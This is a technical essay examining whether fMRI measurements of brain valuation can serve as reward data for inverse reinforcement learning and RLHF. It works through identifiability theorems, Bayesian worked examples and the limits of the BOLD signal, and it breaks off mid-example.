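# Whether fMRI Measurements of Value Can Supply the Reward Signal for Inverse Reinforcement Learning

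## The proposal, and how reward inference and brain scanning work

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of machine-learning methods for inferring what a person wants from what they do. The methods use a record of behaviour, such as a driver's routes, to produce a reward function, which is a rule that gives each situation a number for how good it is in itself. This is useful to engineers because many tasks are easier to demonstrate than to specify. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen across the brain, and neuroscientists have long used it to study how people respond to rewards.

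Behaviour alone does not determine what a person wants, because different reward functions can fit the same choices equally well. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) count this among the basic challenges of the field. Some authors therefore propose measuring valuation in the brain, either alongside behaviour or instead of it. Whether this can work depends on what exactly counts as reward in IRL and on what a scanner measures.

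### Reward, value and prediction error

In reinforcement learning, an agent moves between states by choosing actions. For example, a woman at home each morning can choose between two actions, walking to a bakery or staying at home. Her possible states are being at home, standing in the bakery queue and eating a pastry. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability that she takes action a in state s. The reward r(s) measures how good a state is in itself. Suppose it is 0 for being at home, −1 for the queue and 10 for the pastry.

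Value looks ahead. It is the total reward she can expect from a state onward, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[ r(s₀) + γr(s₁) + γ²r(s₂) + … ], where s₀ = s

Here E is the average over the futures her policy could bring about, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the story ends when she eats the pastry. Eating then has a value of 10. The queue is unpleasant, with a reward of −1, but its value is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 because it leads to the pastry. Being at home has a value of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2.

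The reward prediction error compares what happens with what she expected. If s′ is the next state, then

δ = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

On an ordinary morning the error in the queue is −1 + 9 − 8 = 0. If the baker sells out while she waits, the next state is worth nothing to her and the error is −1 + 0 − 8 = −9. Learning algorithms use this error to correct their estimates. In Q-learning, which Rawat and Rust describe in detail, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action in each state, and after every step it adds a fraction of the error to that estimate. The same rule works for state values. With a fraction of 0.1, one sold-out morning lowers the value of the queue from 8 to 7.1.

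So on an ordinary morning, at a single moment in the queue, her reward is −1, her value is 8 and her prediction error is 0. A brain signal that tracked one of these perfectly would be a poor measure of the other two.

### Inferring reward from behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced IRL as the problem of recovering a reward function from behaviour assumed to be optimal. Many later methods start with a trial reward function, work out how an agent pursuing that reward would act, compare the result with the recorded behaviour, and adjust the reward function, repeating these steps until the two match as closely as possible. People do not choose the same way every time, so the usual model makes the probability of taking action a in state s proportional to exp Q(s, a), which makes better actions more likely but not certain. The process that turns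 a person's reward function into behaviour, rational or not, is called the planner. The algorithm does not observe the planner, so it has to assume a form for it.

With enough data, inverse reinforcement learning works at large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps system that learned a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

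The woman's recorded walks to the bakery every morning fit more than one reward function. She may want the pastry, or she may be indifferent to it but enjoy chatting in the queue. With a reward of 2 for the queue and 0 for eating, going is still better than staying at home. Her behaviour would differ between the two cases only if circumstances changed. For example, if the bakery started to deliver, she would stay at home if she wanted the pastry but keep walking if she enjoyed the queue. If she walks there out of habit, the inference can also go wrong because she is not pursuing reward in the way the algorithm assumes. Theorems establish the exact extent of this ambiguity.

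### What an fMRI scan records

When neurons in a region become more active, the body sends that region more oxygenated blood than it uses up, and the change in oxygen slightly alters the local magnetic field. The scanner measures this alteration, called the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal, one value at a time for each voxel, a small block of brain tissue. fMRI averages over the responses of hundreds of thousands of neurons, according to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of how neuroscience might help make AI systems safe. The signal is also slow. After a brief burst of neural activity, it rises and falls over many seconds, a pattern called the haemodynamic response. The person has to lie still in the scanner throughout.

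A few brain regions recur in studies of reward. The ventral striatum, which lies deep in the brain and includes the nucleus accumbens, has activity that follows reward and prediction error. It receives signals from dopamine neurons, which fire more when an outcome is better than expected and less when it is worse. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), behind the forehead, is more active the more people want something, whether food, money or another good. The neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex, the amygdala and the insula also respond in many valuation tasks.

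Researchers established most of this by forward inference, which goes from a known mental process to brain activity. For example, an experimenter offers people money and sees which voxels respond. Reverse inference goes from brain activity to the mental process behind it. Reading reward from a scan is reverse inference, and it can be wrong even when the forward evidence is good, because a region that responds to money may also respond to many other things. In practice, researchers read reward with a decoder, a statistical model that learns to predict a label, such as a rating or a choice, from the pattern of activity across voxels.

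### Proposals to bring the scan into reward inference

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Conditioned on Brain Scan* (Moyo, 2019), an early proposal, would use scans to predict actions rather than to supply a reward signal. A person would wear a suit of sensors and a portable fMRI scanner, though Moyo conceded that no such scanner existed. One neural network would learn to predict the person's next action from the current scan and surroundings. Another would learn to generate the next scan from the same inputs, so that a robot could later use a sequence of generated brain states to behave as the person would. The design assumes that brain state and surroundings together determine what someone does next, and it treats a scan as if it captured the whole state of the brain. Despite the title, it does not recover a reward function but copies the person's policy, including mistakes.

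*NeuroAI for AI Safety* proposes identifying the reward functions that the brain implements. If researchers knew these functions, they could build the desirable ones into AI systems and leave out others, such as those behind aggression or power-seeking. The survey suggests two ways of using brain signals to identify them.

One approach is to work backwards from prediction errors. Rearranging the formula above gives r(s) = δ + V(s) − γV(s′), so anyone who knew the errors and the values could calculate the reward. For the queue, it is 0 + 8 − 9 = −1. The errors alone are not enough, because on an ordinary morning they are zero in every state, both for the woman who wants the pastry and for the woman who wants the chat. The values would have to come from a further measurement, or from a complete record of errors since learning began, together with the starting values and the learning rate. The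 survey also cautions that signals in the reward circuit are of several kinds, depend on the person's internal state and change over time. Reward itself has many components, shifts over a lifetime, and much of it falls as a need is met. A third pastry is worth less than the first, so a reward function for pastry has to take hunger into account.

The survey's other suggestion is to keep IRL and condition it on brain data, which could reduce both the ambiguity and the reliance on assumptions about rationality. The survey calls this approach underexplored. Most of the existing studies it describes instead infer a reward function from behaviour and then look for its traces in the brain. *Inverse reinforcement learning captures value representations in the reward circuit* (Lee, Oh and Ahn, 2024), a preliminary study of real-time driving, inferred the reward from the driving and used the scans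 to check it. The survey also criticises IRL for being limited to small state spaces. The Google Maps work has largely overcome that limit for behavioural data, using 110 million trips, but nobody has brain scans from that many trips.

Donoso (2026) makes the most general case for brain data in *Toward brain-trained humanoid robots*. Let B(t) be a person's brain activity over time, A(t) the person's observable actions, and B*(t) the data that a scanner or other device collects. All voluntary actions arise from brain activity, so A(t) is a projection of B(t) and contains only part of its information. Donoso hypothesises that B*(t) could include parts of B(t) that never show up in A(t). The first claim is hard to dispute, but the hypothesis does not follow from it. A scan is a partial and noisy record of the brain, and it could miss what behaviour reveals. Any information it adds could also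 concern attention or effort rather than reward.

In *Human brain data*, Donoso (2026) applies the argument to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training language models. In RLHF, people rate or compare a language model's answers, a reward model learns to predict those judgements, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Donoso regards ratings as surface-level information and thinks neural signals of reward, confidence, surprise or conflict could supply a deeper representation of what people prefer.

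The resulting scheme has the name "reinforcement learning from human brain". An annotator evaluates an answer y to a prompt x while a device records brain activity, and software reduces the activity of valuation regions such as the ventral striatum or vmPFC to a single number, B(x, y). Training then maximises the average of

R(x, y) + αB(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

R is the ordinary reward model, α sets the weight of the brain signal B, and the last term penalises the model being trained for drifting from its earlier policy π₀. When α is zero, this is plain RLHF. During training the model writes many answers that no annotator sees, so another model would have to predict B for them from the recorded examples. Donoso intends the signal to complement ratings, not replace them, and notes that developers of large general-purpose models do not yet train them this way.

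This formula rewards whatever B measures. If B rises when a reader is startled as well as when a reader is pleased, training will push the model towards startling answers. Donoso acknowledges this difficulty, which the psychologist Russell Poldrack analysed in 2006. According to the robotics paper, reverse inference "must be conducted with care" but remains valid and can predict well, especially within a specific task. That qualification matters here because annotators judge jokes, medical advice and computer code, and a decoder that works for one may not work for another.

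Some working systems already use simpler devices than fMRI scanners. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) describes image generation guided by satisfaction read from scalp electrodes, and *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) uses a light-based measure of blood flow in robot learning.

### Three uses of a decoded signal

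These proposals ask different things of the brain signal, and evidence that defeats one of them may leave another standing.

In the most ambitious use, the researcher shows people situations, decodes a number for each, and uses that number as the reward label r(s), perhaps after rescaling. The labels are correct only if the linking assumption, the rule that connects the measured signal to reward, holds. If the signal measures value instead, the bakery queue gets a label of 8 when its reward is −1. The αB term in Donoso's formula is a weaker version of this use, because the formula also includes ratings, which can offset the signal.

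A decoded signal can also serve as extra evidence beside behaviour. In the language of probability, and supposing that behaviour and scan are independent given the reward function and the planner,

P(r | behaviour, scan) ∝ P(r) × P(behaviour | r, planner) × P(scan | r)

The two explanations of the bakery trips predict the same walks, so behaviour cannot separate them. Suppose that a certain brain response to the sight of pastry is four times as likely if the woman wants pastry as if she wants company. Seeing that response multiplies the odds that she wants pastry by four (the Bayes factor), so even odds become an 80 percent probability. The signal only has to be more likely under one reward function than under another, and the researcher has to know roughly by how much. It does not have to equal reward. A weak signal does little harm if the researcher knows it is weak, but it can do a lot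 of harm if the researcher believes it is strong.

The remaining use infers reward from behaviour and uses the scan to model the planner, meaning how the person chose. Donoso's robotics paper gives an example from imitation learning, where a robot copies actions without inferring a reward. The paper weights each human demonstration by 1 − σ(B), where B is now a neural signal of uncertainty and σ maps it to the range from 0 to 1, so the robot learns less from hesitant actions. In IRL, the same signal could set how much weight the algorithm gives each choice as evidence of what the person wants. Donoso sensibly requires the neural signal to offer some advantage over reaction times, pauses and corrective movements, and researchers should also compare it with asking people how confident they were.

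If the first of these uses succeeded completely, much of IRL would become unnecessary. A researcher who had measured the reward in many situations could fit a function from situations to rewards by ordinary regression, without a planner. Inference from behaviour would matter only for people and situations that had not been scanned, and the measured rewards could help even there. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a method for cases where the rewards behind some behaviour are already known. A model learns to map behaviour directly to reward, with no separate model of how people choose. Scans of a few hundred people might in principle supply those known rewards, and the trained model could then infer rewards from everyone else's behaviour. It would also repeat any error in the measurements, so if the scanner had measured value or surprise instead of reward, the model would infer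 value or surprise for people who had never been scanned.

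## Theorems on inferring reward: what the data must supply

Behaviour does not determine the reward function, even when the person is perfectly rational and the record of choices is infinitely long. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised the large set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The simplest example, given in The Gradient's introduction to the field, *Learning from humans*, is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal because no outcome is better than any other. To choose from the set, Ng and Russell picked the reward function under which the observed policy beats other policies by the widest margin. They described this as a heuristic, and a person's choices are no evidence that the margin is wide.

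### Changes of reward that leave behaviour the same

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that the same is true of a less obvious change, potential-based shaping. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that gives each state a number. Whenever the person moves from state s to state s′, add to the reward

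F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The best policy stays the same whatever Φ is.

In the bakery example, the rewards were 0 for being at home, −1 for the queue and 10 for the pastry, and the discount factor γ was 0.9. Suppose the queue has a potential of 5 and everything else has a potential of 0. Setting out from home now adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and moving on from the queue subtracts 5. The new rewards are 4.5, −6 and 10, which describe a woman who enjoys setting out and hates queuing. Going to the bakery is still worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 10 = 7.2 to her, exactly as before. After discounting, the deduction for leaving a state cancels the bonus for entering it, so every route from the same starting point gains or loses the same total.

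Any bonus for progress must be taken back in full when the progress is undone. Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a bicycle that loses a point at every step until it reaches a goal worth 100. If it gains 3 extra points for each step in the right direction and loses nothing extra for steps back, riding in circles becomes better than reaching the goal. In 1998, a learning agent with a similar bonus did circle its starting point, at a distance of 20 to 50 metres. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, apart from rescaling, adding a potential-based term is the only change to a reward that preserves the best policy in every environment. An error in a measured reward is therefore harmless if it has the form of a potential, as it does when a researcher mistakes prediction error for reward (Φ is then the value function), but an error of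 another form may change what a robot learns to do.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly what different kinds of data leave undetermined about reward. Optimal choices reveal less than the shaping theorem suggests, because a rejected option can have any reward that keeps it worse than the chosen one. For example, a woman who goes to the bakery every morning might get a reward of 7 or −100 from staying home with a book, as long as going to the bakery is better for her.

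Imperfect choices carry more information. Suppose, as is usual, that the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its value, and that the woman goes on nine mornings in ten. The value of going then exceeds that of staying by log 9, or about 2.2 units. These units are relative to the noise in her choices, so a researcher who does not know how noisy her choices are cannot distinguish a strong preference with a lot of noise from a weak one with little. Skalse and colleagues stress that results of this kind depend on the precise form of the noise.

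According to Rawat and Rust, economists and machine-learning researchers use the same formula but explain the noise in people's choices differently. In the economists' models, a person always does what is best for her, and her choices look random only because the observer can't see part of her reward, such as how tired she feels that morning. In IRL models, she has a taste for varying what she does. If the economists are right, a brain signal that fluctuates from one morning to the next could reflect real changes in reward.

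### What later theorems add

Work from 2025 and 2026 has made these limits more precise without removing them. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that choices depend only on differences in value between the actions available in a state, so they cannot reveal a change that raises all the values equally. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes the failure to the model itself, which means a better estimator could not fix it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general state spaces and adds that behaviour provides no information about rewards the person has no chance of encountering. Researchers usually respond with a normalisation, such as setting the reward of one action in each state to zero. This selects one reward function by convention, and a brain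 measurement could in principle replace the conventional value with a measured one.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contains the formula that shows what the measurement would have to be. In the standard noisy model, and leaving out the dependence on time, the reward functions that fit a policy π are

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)]

where ν is a version of the value function that also counts the noise. There is exactly one reward function for each ν. A scanner that measured value in every state would therefore settle the reward, provided that its readings were in the same units as the logarithms of the choice probabilities.

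If staying at home has a reward of 0, the reward of setting out for the woman who goes on nine mornings in ten is 2.2 − 0.9ν(queue). If the measured value of the queue is 2, the reward of setting out is 0.4 and she enjoys it. If the measured value is 4, the reward is −1.4 and she dislikes it. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to correct an error in the measured value, and the inferred reward is wrong by 0.9 times that error.

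Watching her in more than one environment also narrows the choice, as when the bakery starts to deliver. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch analysed the standard noisy model in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, and Skalse and colleagues cite their work as evidence that combining tasks reduces ambiguity. But Skalse and colleagues also proved a theorem about moving a learned reward to a new environment. If the reward can depend on an action's outcome, and the chances of the outcomes change, behaviour in the old environment puts no limit on the action's average reward in the new one. Suppose the bakery has sold out on half of all mornings, and arriving is worth 10 to her when there is pastry and −2 when there is none, for an average of 4. Rewards of 0 with pastry and 8 without also average 4 and produce the same behaviour. Once the bakery bakes enough for everyone, arriving is worth 10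 under the first reward function and 0 under the second, so the two lead to very different predictions.

A measurement at each outcome would distinguish these two reward functions, because it would show how she responds to the pastry and to the empty shelf. This is the best theoretical case for brain data. Skalse and colleagues proved that if each of two data sources resolves an ambiguity about the reward function that the other leaves, combining them leaves strictly less ambiguity than either does alone. They add that most existing sources are ambiguous in similar ways, so a different kind of source would be useful. Their theorems assume unlimited data and a correct model of how the data arise, and brain scanning provides neither.

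People are also often still learning what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) considered an observer who has to guess the rewards by watching someone learn. They first assumed only that the learner's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero. The observer can then predict the best action well by naming whatever the learner last did in that state. But no method is guaranteed to get the sizes of the rewards right, and the observer's total error can grow in proportion to the time spent watching. Under the stronger assumption that the learner chooses according to the exponential formula and its estimates converge on the truth, the observer can recover the sizes from how often the learner takes each action.

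### When the planner is unknown

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers the case without any such assumption. It describes a person as a pair (p, R), where the planner p maps the reward function R to a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The researcher sees only π and has to infer both p and R from it.

A man who always picks cake over salad may be rational, with a reward of 1 for cake and 0 for salad and a planner that maximises reward. He may be anti-rational, with a reward of −1 for cake and 0 for salad and a planner that minimises reward. Or he may have a fixed habit, with a reward of 0 for both and a planner that returns "cake" whatever the reward function is. All three pairs of reward and planner predict his behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that every reward function is compatible with every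 policy, since there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. Watching the man for longer does not help, because the anti-rational reading can also explain any further behaviour, including crossing town for cake or saying he loves it.

A preference for simple explanations gives little reason to reject the anti-rational reading, even if that reading seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and reward. Such a program needs only one short further step to produce the policy, so no pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. A few lines of code also turn the policy into a fixed habit with zero reward, so the habit is about as simple as any explanation can be. The anti-rational reading is the rational one with two minus signs added, so the two are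 almost equally simple.

An accurate account of a real person is probably longer than either, though Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture. It would have to explain, for example, how much an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. Their simplicity results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the true pair was the shortest. They considered counting a program's running time as well as its length, and requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex. Counting running time does not rule out the reading that a person acts only from habit. The equal-complexity rule excludes the three simplest readings but allows mixtures of them, such as a man who acts from habit in half of all situations.

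The result matters for any statistical method. The probability of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

and it has no definite value until someone supplies P(p), the prior probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call the beliefs that fill this gap normative assumptions, and observe that people make them whenever they judge what someone else wants. One could appeal to evolution, which would hardly have favoured creatures that seek out what is worst for them, but that treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, and Armstrong and Mindermann reject this. Ordinary IRL escapes the problem by assuming that people are rational apart from some noise. That is a reasonable guess about cake and a poor one about gambling or procrastination.

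### Adding a measurement from the brain

Armstrong and Mindermann considered looking inside the agent. In an appendix, they describe Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand and has to call or fold. She should call if she wants Bob's money and thinks she will win, or if she wants to please Bob by letting him win and thinks she will lose. With one possible program inside her, she estimates her chances from the cards and calls to win the money. With another, she concludes from Bob's confident manner that she is losing and calls to please him. Her action is the same, but anyone who could read the program would know what she wanted.

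This works only if the parts of the program mean what they seem to mean. A variable named "probability of winning" might hold something else, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that in a human the "symbols" to be interpreted are in the brain. Their example also suggests a modest use for a scan. A researcher could tell the two programs apart by finding out whether Alice's decision drew on the cards or on Bob's manner. That is a fact about her planner, so the researcher would not need to find reward in her brain.

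For reward itself, the difficulty appears when the joint likelihood includes the linking assumption, k. If D is the record of choices and m the measurement from the scan, and the two are again independent given the rest, then

P(D, m | R, p, k) = P(D | R, p) × P(m | R, p, k)

To find R, the researcher multiplies this by the prior probabilities of R, p and k, then sums over every planner p and every link k. Suppose the man looks at cake and at salad in the scanner, and m is his brain's response to cake minus its response to salad. In the simplest case, m equals kR plus noise. R is now the reward of cake minus the reward of salad, and k is +1 if activity rises with reward and −1 if it falls.

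| Reading | Reward of cake minus salad | Probability of choosing cake | Expected signal if k = +1 | Expected signal if k = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | +1 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Habit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose ten scans give an average signal of +1, the noise in each scan has a standard deviation of 1, and the three readings were equally likely before the scans. If the researcher knows that k is +1, the evidence favours the rational reading over the habit by a factor of about 150, and over the anti-rational reading by a factor of nearly 500 million. The probability that the man wants cake rises from one third to more than 99 percent, which no amount of behavioural data could have achieved.

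Now suppose the researcher considers a positive and a negative link between reward and brain activity equally likely. Habit is still an improbable explanation, but the scans are just as likely if the man is anti-rational and his brain activity falls with reward as if he is rational and his activity rises with it. Each of these two explanations has a probability of just under 50 percent, and further scans will not distinguish them. In general, reversing the signs of the reward, the planner and the link together leaves the joint likelihood unchanged.

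The sign has to come from outside these data. Neuroscientists find it by calibration, using forward inference to show, for example, that activity rises with money. To conclude that it rises with reward, they have to assume that people want money, which is the kind of assumption about reward and planner that the scan was meant to replace. But this assumption is much easier to accept than a complete theory of human choice, since hardly anyone doubts that most people would rather gain twenty dollars than lose it. If the link holds across situations, one calibration could settle the sign for thousands of choices that are open to doubt. That would require a link found with money to hold also for cake and for the far less tangible things that people care about.

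### How errors in the human model affect the inferred reward

Every model of how people choose is somewhat wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much this distorts the inferred reward. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the model's predicted distribution of choices is from the person's actual distribution. They measured the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true reward parameters θ* and the inferred parameters θ̃.

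A tiny error in the model of a person's behavior can ruin the inference of their reward. Hong and colleagues showed that, for any set of recorded actions on a continuous scale, there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the model in every state, yet for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest squared error that the range of parameters allows. They constructed this person by altering the probabilities at exactly the recorded actions. For example, a driver might be especially likely to turn the wheel by 3.02 degrees, the recorded angle, but not by 3.01 or 3.03. Real people do not behave this way, and Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice.

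Their more hopeful theorem adds a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla popular again. Under this condition,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL divergence]

where c measures how strongly the condition holds, and the average on the right covers the states that the person visits. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04. Hong and colleagues found simple navigation problems that break the condition, but in their tests on grid mazes and the game Lunar Lander, which included demonstrations by real people, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the reward.

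This supports using brain data to improve the model of the planner. If a scan revealed when a person was guessing or acting from habit, the model's predictions would move closer to the person's real choices and the bound would tighten. But the theorem assumes that the data single out one reward function, which is impossible under the shaping theorem unless the researcher has already restricted the candidates. It also does not protect against the anti-rational reading, because a model of a rational person is far from an anti-rational one with the same reward, and it does not cover errors in the link between scan and reward. A small error in the parameters can still do great damage, because some environments amplify small disagreements about reward, as Hong and colleagues note.

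### Demands on reward data

These results imply five requirements for a brain signal. A signal used directly as the reward label must meet all five, while one used as extra evidence may fall short in ways that P(m | R, p, k) accounts for.

The signal must measure reward rather than value. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated to avoid flu. Being vaccinated has value for her but no reward in itself. A system that mistook this value for reward would keep arranging vaccinations after flu had died out. De Font-Reaulx argues that IRL already makes this mistake with behaviour, because its usual formulation treats a person's overall preferences as if they were the basic reward that gave rise to them.

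The measurements also need a common scale with a meaningful zero. If a scanner stretched its reading of the bakery queue more than ninefold relative to its reading of the pastry, the walk would no longer seem worthwhile. The zero matters here because staying at home ends the task early, so adding the same constant to every reward changes the totals for going and staying by different amounts. It is easier to overlook than the scale because it makes no difference in a task that never ends or always lasts equally long. Subtracting 5 from every reward lowers the total for going to −5 − 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 5 = −6.35 and the total for staying to −5, so a robot that trusted these readings would keep the woman at home.

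Each reading must also be matched to the right state and action, where the right state is the one the person believes they are in. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman who prefers a bakery in a closed courtyard but settles for fast food because she does not realise she can reach the bakery through unlocked buildings. In simulated mazes based on this story, standard IRL inferred with confidence that such a person preferred the option they had settled for. A method that inferred the person's beliefs about the maze along with the reward got the preference right, and its answers were closer to those of 100 human judges. The paper also gives a bound on the loss from ignoring those beliefs. The bound is proportional to γ/(1 − γ)², which is 90 when γ is 0.9, so even a slight mismatch can cause a large loss. The same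 problem applies to brain responses, because they depend on what the person perceives, at a moment the researcher has to identify.

The data must cover situations the person has never faced. De Font-Reaulx would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had to act on that preference. A scanner has an advantage here, since researchers can show people pictures or descriptions of situations no one would want to arrange. They cannot do so for everything, and they have to assume that responses to a picture carry over to the real thing. De Font-Reaulx proposes inferring unseen values from more basic ones. Nearly everyone cares about staying healthy, so nearly everyone will object to the scorpion. This inference starts from the basic rewards, so it works only if the signal measures the right quantity.

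Finally, the error in the signal must not vary with the situation. Random error, whose size later sections estimate, averages out over repeated scans, but an error that depends on what the person is looking at does not. Suppose the man who eats cake from habit is indifferent to it, but its bright icing raises the signal by 1. His scans will look the same as those of a man who wants cake. After ten scans the researcher would be more than 99 percent sure that he wanted it, and every further scan would make the researcher surer of this mistake.

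## Measurement studies: the delay, blur, scale and repeatability of the fMRI signal

Several steps separate an fMRI reading from neural activity. Each step can alter the timing, size or even the sign of the signal, and a decoder has to work with the final signal.

### From neurons to a number per voxel

Active brain cells take oxygen from haemoglobin, the protein that carries it in red blood cells. *Advances in High-Field BOLD fMRI* explains that haemoglobin becomes strongly magnetic when it loses its oxygen, which weakens the signal that the scanner picks up. But blood flow to the active area also increases, bringing more oxygen than the cells use. The blood there soon contains less deoxygenated haemoglobin than before, so the BOLD signal rises. It usually peaks about five seconds after a brief burst of activity.

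Early whole-brain scans took 2 to 3 seconds to measure every voxel, and some newer ones take less than a second. A typical voxel measures 2 to 4 millimetres on each side, and the grey matter of the cortex has roughly 50,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, according to *Forging a path to mesoscopic imaging success*. A voxel full of grey matter therefore contains between 400,000 and 3.2 million neurons. Its reading also includes some activity from just outside its borders, because blood carries the effects into the voxel. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* models each voxel as a weighted average of the activity around it, over a distance that varies from person to person. If some neurons in a voxel respond to a pastry and others to its price, the reading combines both responses.

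Logothetis (2008), in *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI*, argued that this averaging over masses of neurons limits fMRI more than the hardware does. *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2012) described electrode recordings made in the visual cortex of monkeys during scanning. The BOLD signal followed the input to a region and the processing within it more closely than the region's output. In some cases the BOLD response stayed just as strong when the neurons stopped firing. Excitation and inhibition can also rise together, which uses energy and raises the signal without changing the region's output. If the same holds in the ventral striatum, a strong signal there may partly reflect input from dopamine neurons, regardless of the striatum's own output.

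### When BOLD and oxygen use disagree

The usual reading of a BOLD increase as more neural activity depends on blood flow rising by a larger percentage than oxygen use. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, tested whether this is true across the cortex. They scanned 40 people who did arithmetic, recalled events from their lives, did an easy task with letters, and rested. Besides the BOLD signal, they measured the quantities needed to calculate oxygen use:

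oxygen use = oxygen in arterial blood × blood flow × extraction fraction

The extraction fraction is the share of delivered oxygen that the tissue removes. In voxels where arithmetic raised the BOLD signal, blood flow rose by 6.5 percent on average and oxygen use by 3.1 percent. The extraction fraction must therefore have fallen by about 3 percent (1.031/1.065 ≈ 0.97). The blood kept more of its oxygen, and the BOLD signal rose by 0.37 percent. If oxygen use instead rose by 23 percent and blood flow by only 5 percent, the extraction fraction would rise by 17 percent and the BOLD signal would fall, even though the neurons were working much harder.

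Epp and colleagues reported that oxygen use changed in the opposite direction to the BOLD signal in about 40 percent of the voxels with a significant BOLD change. Oxygen use fell in 31 percent of the voxels where arithmetic raised the BOLD signal, and rose in 66 percent of those where arithmetic lowered it. A replication with ten people, using matched voxel sizes, again gave 40 percent. The mismatch is hard to attribute to peculiar voxels, because the same voxels could show it in one task and not in another. Some had a higher BOLD signal during the memory task and a lower one during arithmetic, but their oxygen use rose on average in both, by 3.5 and 1.7 percent. The BOLD signal alone would have suggested that their activity rose in the memory task and fell during arithmetic.

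*Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty in metabolic estimates* (2026) soon challenged the 40 percent figure by reanalysing the data from 38 of the 40 people. Estimates of oxygen use varied greatly between participants, and the original analysis had classified each voxel by the group's typical value without testing whether that value differed reliably from zero. In 77 percent of the voxels, it did not. Among voxels whose BOLD signal rose, oxygen use reliably rose in 26 percent and reliably fell in 0.4 percent. Among voxels whose BOLD signal fell, it reliably fell in 1.7 percent and rose in 14.6 percent. The reanalysis also cites a simulation by Huth in which BOLD and oxygen use always moved together, but moderate noise made about 40 percent of voxels appear to show them moving in opposite directions.

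One peer reviewer of the reanalysis pointed out that a voxel without a reliable change in oxygen use may really have had no change, which would be surprising if its BOLD signal had risen. Another asked whether the reanalysis had added noise by calculating oxygen use differently from Epp and colleagues.

The original figure probably overstates the problem, at least for increases. Decreases look unreliable in both analyses, and independent evidence also counts against them. *Task-evoked deactivations* measured the brain's glucose use with positron emission tomography, which follows a radioactive tracer through the body. In regions where the BOLD signal fell during a task, glucose use did not fall, and in several it rose.

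This asymmetry complicates reward inference, which must identify what people dislike as well as what they like. A fall in the vmPFC signal may not mean that an option is bad, because the vmPFC belongs to the default mode network, a set of regions that typically show BOLD decreases during demanding tasks. Epp and colleagues also found contradictory voxels to be especially common in that network. In the joint likelihood, a researcher should therefore be less sure of the link k when the signal falls than when it rises. How much less is unknown, because the study's participants did arithmetic and recalled memories but were not offered rewards.

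### Delay and blur

The BOLD signal is slow, which causes two problems, delay and blur. The delay is easy to correct. If a single event happens at a known time and the response peaks five seconds later, the researcher reads the scan taken five seconds after the event. The blur is harder to correct because the response to one event continues after the next event begins.

A common simple model of the haemodynamic response is

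h(t) ∝ t⁵e^(−t)

where t is the time in seconds since the event. It peaks at t = 5. If the peak has a height of 1, the response is 0.57 at 3 seconds and 0.73 at 7 seconds.

Suppose a driver in a simulator overtakes a lorry and two seconds later sees a traffic light turn green. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards of the two events, and suppose for now that the signal measures reward and that overlapping responses simply add up. The readings 5 and 7 seconds after the overtaking are then

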